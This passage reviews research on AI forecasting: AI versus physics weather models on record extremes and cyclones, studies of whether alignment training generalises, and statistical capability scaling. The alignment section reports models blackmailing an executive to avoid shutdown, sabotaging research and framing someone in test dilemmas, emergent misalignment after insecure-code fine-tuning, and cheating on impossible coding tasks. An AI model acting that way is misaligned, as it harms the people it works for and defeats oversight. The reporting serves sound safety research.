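In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of real record-breaking weather from three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with those from HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using data from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

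The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and that those that forecast probabilities would probably share it.

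Two groups disputed this in October 2026. They pointed out that the three AI models issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict an average. If the old record is 39 degrees, and 36, 38, 40 and 42 degrees are all equally likely, the best forecast by squared error is 39. That forecast will be 1 degree too low if the temperature reaches 40 and 3 degrees too low if it reaches 42. The error on record days therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is the best possible by squared error. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, also found that AI forecasts were highly accurate but unphysically smooth, which is one reason to check more than the average error.

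Averaging explains the growing errors, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES was more accurate than the AI models. HRES is a single simulation. If its forecast were one of the four temperatures chosen at random, its average squared error on 42-degree days would be 14, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39. HRES therefore probably had some other advantage on record days. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored HRES against its own starting fields and the AI models against ERA5. HRES was also more accurate when they used its starting fields for both, but that reference may favour HRES.

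A fairer test compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. In the example, an ensemble with the right probabilities would give a record a 50% chance. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble for 2022. They also included the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since many weather services correct their forecasts before issuing them.

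| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction removes most of the physics ensemble's disadvantage in the last column, so an easily fixed bias caused many of its missed records. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

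*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year, using records from 1979 to 2021. The end date matters because the tested version of WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021, so an event that broke a record based only on the years to 2017 might not have been new to it. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin. For heat, their advantage grew as the margin increased, partly because the physics ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, it shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. In the same paper, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of single forecasts for 2020.

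The AI models in Zhang's study may be more useful for predicting extremes than their raw forecasts indicate. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities using the best statistical fit. After conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, according to Wessel and colleagues, such studies fit the conversion to the same data they use for scoring, so they measure a model's potential rather than what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

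The newer results are good evidence that AI weather models do not generally fail on local heat and cold records. But predicting a local record is a weaker test than the one Sun and colleagues ran, which removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data. A record temperature for May in one place may be normal there in July, or normal in May somewhere warmer. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the training data contained similar storms elsewhere. Tests on local records are therefore more like removing strong cyclones from a single ocean, after which FourCastNet kept some of its skill.

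### Accurate tracks and weak winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored the predicted positions for 41 of the 2025 storms, leaving out those that a tracking program found in too few forecasts. For about 90% of the 41 storms, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics ensemble did.

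That figure is for the best model in one season. The study tested other AI models on the earlier group of storms, and the better one beat the physics ensemble on 68% of the 106 storms scored. The study included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

The AI models predicted intensity less successfully. In 2025, both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. In the AI models' storms, lower pressure still went with stronger wind almost as consistently as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88).

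These results don't refute Sun and colleagues' finding. FourCastNet also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well with and without strong cyclones in its training data. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not unusual even when the cyclone is. More importantly, the models in the newer study had strong cyclones in their training data. One version of GenCast, for instance, had trained on all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2018. These models should be compared with the FourCastNet networks trained on the full data, which also handled Category 5 storms fairly well but made them too weak. To refute the earlier finding, somebody would have to retrain a newer model without strong cyclones and show that it can still predict them.

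The weak winds probably have a different cause that is easier to fix. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, attribute them to training data with cells about 28 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. They trained a new model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on this data and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their peak winds. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, it predicted intensity better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics model. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

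The new model's input is as coarse as before, so the coarse data must contain useful information about peak winds. The network needed measured winds in training to learn how to use that information. As with training on several grids, the fix was to add data from the scale that users care about. The study doesn't test intensities beyond the training data either, since the researchers retrained the model for each test year on all data through the end of the previous year.

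### Generating storms outside the training data

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports more success beyond the training data, though on a different task. Its model, StormGen, generates many possible continuations of a storm from the first hours of rain. Engineers could use these to test flood defences against storms missing from a short rainfall record.

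From hourly rainfall data for southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, the researchers withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated 32 continuations for each one. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of these were within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 50 millimetres an hour, this means a duration of 32 to 50 hours and a peak of 40 to 62.5 millimetres an hour. The share didn't fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

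This is successful extrapolation, but the test differs from FourCastNet's in two ways. StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm, though not given the particular storm's duration or peak, while FourCastNet had to predict that a cyclone would intensify. The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included storms that were just as long or just as intense, but none that were both. Combining familiar extremes is probably easier than exceeding all of them.

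The Hurricane Harvey test shows that generating plausible storms is easier than getting their probabilities right. StormGen produced 64 continuations for two watersheds in Houston from a single hour of rain. The median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460 millimetres. The reference value was 168 millimetres, which is within the generated range but well below the median. One storm can't establish a bias, but StormGen's storms were also generally longer and wetter than the reference storms. An engineer could use the generated storms to test how a drainage system would perform in a storm like Harvey. Tsao and colleagues warn that the generated storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such a storm will occur.

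## Experiments on whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Exam scores and the accuracy of weather forecasts measure skill, which is what a model can do. Safety depends more on behaviour, which is what a model tends to do when it has several options. A model that can write a convincing blackmail letter may never send one, or only in unusual situations.

Models with similar skills can behave differently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of one model, one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, one on documents about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. The three versions differed in how often they chose the better action in multiple-choice questions about AI misconduct. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their skills, because all three did about equally well on hard science questions and programming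 problems.

A good result on one safety test is also weak evidence about how a model will do on another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. Even a superficial change to a test can alter the result. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged fictional cancer research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

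Relying on a safety test's results in a new setting requires separate evidence that the tested behaviour carries over. Researchers look for this evidence by training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another.

### Training on the test and training on something else

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is working through a company's email when it learns that it will soon be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Two others offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

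The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but the good behaviour didn't fully carry over to agents.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas much like those in the test, keeping only the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They got much better results when they generated the transcripts with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, then removed those instructions before training.

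In the last dataset, by contrast, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
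| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The last two rows show similar results, but the models differed in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on ethical advice had the best overall result. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the misbehaviour rate on the dilemmas but not in the audits, so a developer who tested only on the dilemmas would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

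Anthropic had a similar experience with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (Those two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.)

The content of the answers in the advice dataset mattered more than how different the dataset was from the test. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The dataset also wasn't completely independent of the test, because the process that generated it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance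 the model's own interests.

### Reading about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. None of this text was written as a chat, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. After some general chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The improvement survived a further round of reinforcement learning. But that round used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive long training on other tasks, such as programming.

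OpenAI's experiment with the three versions of one model gave a much less encouraging result. Two of the versions had each trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well or badly. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training. The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them:

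- On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions came out in the expected order.
- On five of seven chat tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. On one of the others, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better.
- On tests of agents, the average scores of the three versions didn't differ significantly.

Anthropic's largest collection of documents was about the same size as OpenAI's, so the amount of text can't explain the disagreement. But Anthropic's documents explained principles at length, and it then trained its models with rewards for harmlessness, while OpenAI's documents described particular choices and its models had no such training. The tests also differed, though both companies used a version of the blackmail scenario. On that test, OpenAI's model behaved better after training on documents about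 good AIs than after training on documents about bad ones. Swapping the two sets of documents while keeping everything else the same would show which difference matters.

### Rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training set than a model trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computation. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3, and the average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

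In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test used programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large gain but still leaves a lot of cheating.

In a control experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas the original rewards had improved seven of them. The benefit therefore came from the original rewards and not merely from practice with difficult conversations.

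### When narrow training spreads too far

Transfer can also be harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small dataset) to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

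Betley and colleagues used two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so training on code alone was not enough to cause it. The second control presented insecure code as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the code was the same and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The behaviour that spreads seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Someone who quietly gives a customer dangerous code is behaving badly, but a teacher can show a class the same code without doing anything wrong.

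The same thing happens with medical advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad answers to health questions. One had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and the other had been through the version that rewards good traits. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for good traits |
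| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (health) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at health advice, but the damage spread far less in the second model. The good traits might not be the reason, because the first model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any kind might make behaviour harder to change.

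### Predicting when it will spread

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect in many model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a tiny set of added parameters. The cause is still disputed. One theory is that models learn many characters from their training text, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens an unpleasant one. The persona study supports this theory. It found a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning and was shared across four unrelated domains. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no fine-tuning produced misbehaviour rates of up to 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more domains made the problem worse.

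Other results suggest that the size of the effect is hard to predict from the topic of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Researchers at OpenAI had reported that a little more fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, can reverse the misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

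The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the misalignment rate changed substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. Two studies that report different rates may therefore have observed much the same behaviour. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability, so a model that has become worse at answering questions may look malicious.

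Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning affects answers to some questions more than others. They could predict these differences from the model's internal activity on the test questions before the fine-tuning. If this holds for new models and datasets, developers could find out which behaviours are most at risk before they start training.

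### Automated searches for better training

Researchers usually have time to try only a few training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, excessive agreement with users and invented facts. The trained models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

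For each failure, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five tests at once. The researchers converted each score into the share of the possible improvement:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is a share of 50%, because it closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the tests. For example, shares of 50%, 50% and 0% have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero.

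Each failure had a further held-out test that the agents never saw. On all ten of these tests, the method with the highest search score beat the untrained model. The methods also did better in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which the model handles a simulated situation over one or more turns. When the agents optimised only one test, the result didn't generalise, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found for training on similar dilemmas.

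Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the held-out tests remained. This is direct evidence that the gains carry over to larger models, but only over a small range of sizes. It shows that the methods still helped, but nobody forecast by how much, whereas Marin did forecast loss.

Chen and colleagues' agents also reduced the ten failures in much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they did so through new searches on those models. The experiments therefore don't show that methods found on small models would have worked on the larger ones. In another search, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The search had optimised the score on that same audit,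 so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The researchers also didn't test whether any of the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Does alignment training generalise poorly?

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems to conflict with his colleagues' results from seven months earlier, and with those of Jagadeesh and Chen.

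Lindsey's account and the positive studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while the positive studies show what the best methods can do. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before finding one that worked so well, and each of Chen's winning methods was the best of roughly 150. If most attempts fail to generalise and a few succeed, both accounts are right. In that case, a developer with a new, untested dataset should expect results closer to Lindsey's.

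The results of a training method can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. It may therefore be impossible to say whether training on a dataset generalises well without naming the model and its earlier training, just as a scaling law for a skill holds only for a particular mixture of data.

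The remaining disagreement is about how new the situations are. A held-out test of deception is new to the model, but it is still a short test of a failure researchers already knew about. Lindsey's concerns include AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, which can happen in the middle of long tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at different scales.

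To settle the question, researchers would have to choose in advance a series of tests that differ more and more from the training data, then report how every method they tried performed on them. They would also need to repeat the tests on models of several sizes, after all other training was complete. If most methods still worked on the tests least like the training data, Lindsey's description would be too pessimistic. If only a few did, but the same few worked on every model, developers could rely on those methods even though alignment training often fails to carry over.

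## Statistical studies of many models and many tasks

A model's result on one safety test is weak evidence of how it will do on another, but scores on capability benchmarks are much more strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between those from different categories. The average correlation between OpenAI's alignment tests was 0.11, though those tests covered a narrower range of models, which tends to lower correlations.

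Models' scores on different tasks are correlated, so researchers can estimate one score from others without training new models. They collect the scores of existing models and fit one formula to them. Such a study can cover thousands of models from many developers, including models whose training details are secret, while the models trained for a scaling law usually share one training recipe.

The disadvantage is that nobody controls how the models differ. Newer models tend to have more computation, better data and more training after pretraining, so it is hard to tell which change raised their scores. Developers also tend to publish the models that turned out well. A formula fitted to such data may predict how the next model of the usual kind will perform, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if a developer changed only one thing.

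### A few factors behind many scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using about 100 public models. They collected scores for 77 of these models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models.

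Three such sums, or factors, captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, alone captured nearly 80%. The others mainly reflected reasoning and programming. The 97% is less surprising given that there were only eight benchmarks, three of which tested common sense.

The method has two steps. Within a family f, each factor S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

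S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constants differ between families, because some developers get more skill out of the same computation. The score on a new task then depends only on the factors, through an S-shaped curve σ that is the same for every family:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Suppose one model family needs 10^22 FLOPs to reach a certain set of factors, and another needs 3 × 10^22. A formula based on computation alone would predict a higher score on a new task for the model from the second family, but the observational law predicts the same score for both.

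Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. On four tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, scores that had seemed to jump followed smooth curves when dozens of models were included. Data from models that scored only slightly above chance was often enough to predict where scores would climb. They published their formulas in May 2024 and found in September that the formulas accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

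For agents, they held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks, including GPT-4, and predicted those models' scores from ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The predictions were accurate, and programming skill contributed heavily to them. But the top 10% of at most 100 models is at most ten models, so this evidence is weaker than the results on emergent tasks.

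The prediction for GPT-4 also used GPT-4's own scores on the ordinary tests, so it predicted results on one kind of test from results on another, for a model that already existed. This is useful when agent tests are expensive. To forecast the performance of a model that hasn't been trained yet, a developer would also have to forecast its factors from computation, and that relation holds only within a model family.

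### Putting every model on one scale

If one factor explains most of the variation, a single number may be enough for many purposes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to provide one. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

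expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so Epoch can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last applies the same formula to a model at 174:

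| Capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The formula therefore predicts scores on tests that a model hasn't taken. The last row also shows why old benchmarks stop being informative. At 174, ARC-AGI hardly distinguishes a model from a better one, so the ranking of the best models depends on the harder benchmarks.

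Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the record of 174. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had found that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and by 6 points a year before that. Extending the more recent trend gives 168.0 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.05. Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, and just inside the interval.

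That is only weak evidence of faster progress. The best score moves in steps. In mid-August the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, while the trend line had reached 164.5. The best score therefore went from 2 points below the trend to 6 above it within three months. Shortly before the new record, Epoch also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point".

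A trend in the index also may not hold for a particular task. Epoch AI's researchers warn in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale of difficulty with four, because benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models don't fit a single scale. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

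### The best score for a given amount of computation

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score a developer with a fixed budget can realistically achieve after all the later training. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and tested over 2,000 models themselves.

They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation stay below. They chose this over the average because many of the models are careless modifications of somebody else's, and over the best score because that depends on how many people tried and on who got lucky or cheated. The fitting penalty is 49 times as large when the curve passes below a model's score as when it passes above it by the same amount, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of computation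 fitted about as well as a more flexible one.

To see whether this boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues grouped models on a public leaderboard by four consecutive periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models from each period and tested it on those from the next.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs | As newer models arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some drift |
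| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (exam knowledge) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" here means that the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so up to 4% of them could be above it. Over all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 points. A flat line that ignores computation had an average error of 3.6 points, so taking computation into account helped moderately. When too few models are above the curve, the error can't be more than 2 points, so an average of 2.2 means that in some cases over 4% of the newer models were above it.

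The test covered only amounts of computation that occurred in both periods, so it shows whether a boundary survives a few months of new training methods, not whether it extends to a model with 10 times more computation. The old boundaries mostly still held in a test over a longer period, which used the later models released up to March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOPs, so the 53.9% for mathematics in the table is probably far out of date. On MMLU-Pro they estimate a smaller rise, from 15% to 52%. One likely reason for the smaller rise is that later training can greatly improve how a model works through a problem, while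 a small model can store fewer facts. In the leaderboard data, later training raised scores most on mathematics and instruction following, and much less on the other four benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted factors from their own six benchmarks, and only the first factor clearly rose with computation. Ruan and colleagues had found that the smaller factors generally rose too, but they looked within each model family, where the training recipe varies less.

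### Predicting success on single questions

These methods all predict a model's score on a whole benchmark, but ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") predicts whether a model will get a particular question right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2026.

The researchers first have a language model use written rubrics to rate every question from 0 to 5 on each of ADeLe's 18 scales. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing what one doesn't know. Five are for knowledge of different fields, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. On the scale for formal knowledge, a simple sum might get a 1 and a question that needs advanced expertise a 5.

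The researchers then measure the models with a battery that, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, has about 16,000 questions in 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they keep only questions that demand more logical reasoning than any other ability, since a model might fail the rest for some other reason. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves 90% of these questions at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, its ability is a little above 3. The model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

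Somebody rates the demands of a new question and compares them with the profile. To turn this comparison into a probability of success, the researchers use a random forest, a separate program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. They train it on the demands of earlier questions and the model's results on those questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* profiles 15 models, drawn from OpenAI's models, Meta's Llama models, and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It reports that its forecasts of whether a model would succeed were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and better than those of traditional methods. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeed, since always predicting the more common result can also be right most of the time.

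The researchers also compared ADeLe with a stronger rival, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to predict the result directly from each question. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives results from the preprint. On tasks unlike those used for fitting, the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate was 2.2 percentage points for ADeLe and 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. ADeLe was also better calibrated on familiar kinds of tasks. But on the unfamiliar tasks, it was only marginally better at predicting which questions a model would get right.

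ADeLe's main advantage in a new domain is therefore more trustworthy probabilities, which matter to a customer deciding whether a model is good enough overall. It is less of an advance for catching individual failures. The co-author suspects that the battery has too few hard questions to show a larger difference, and expects harder benchmarks to help.

The ratings can also explain why results don't carry over between tests with similar names. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of a civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires specialised knowledge. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Ruan's factors can't show this because they come from the models and benchmarks in the data, while ADeLe's scales are fixed in advance.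 However, ADeLe doesn't yet have scales for planning and carrying out long tasks, so its profiles are a weaker basis for predictions about agents.

### A skill that did not carry over

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand science well are also good at predicting where it is going, as we would expect if most skills go together. Using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, they asked six models which of four approaches would lead to an advance, whether the advance would happen by a given date, and when it would become public. The results below are for advances after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

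| Model | Which approach (chance: 25%) | Whether it happens (chance: 50%) | Average error in date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4.9 months late |

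The models differ widely in the first column, but this is no help in predicting the second, where they are all close to chance. Llama 3.3 was the worst at choosing approaches and the best at dates. (The models' cutoffs differ, so they faced different sets of advances, and the date errors aren't strictly comparable.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models explain science well but anticipate it poorly. They note that on the yes-or-no questions, the models scored below the 57% that someone would get by always answering "no". However, the models' scores are corrected for leaning towards one answer, and the same correction would probably lower the score for always answering "no" to about 50%.

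A bigger problem with the yes-or-no questions is that GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its cutoff, at 50.3%, although it could have read about those. Many of the questions slightly alter a real finding, so the model has to tell a very specific true result from a plausible false one. A model can fail at that without being bad at forecasting in general. Searching for information from before the cutoff improved the results, but large errors remained.

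The study still shows the risk of predicting one skill from another. Its multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions covered the same scientific advances, so a developer with only the multiple-choice scores would have expected GPT-5.4 to be well ahead on both. A correlation between existing tests is little help in predicting performance on a new task until somebody has tried that task on at least a few models.

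### Leaked questions and related models

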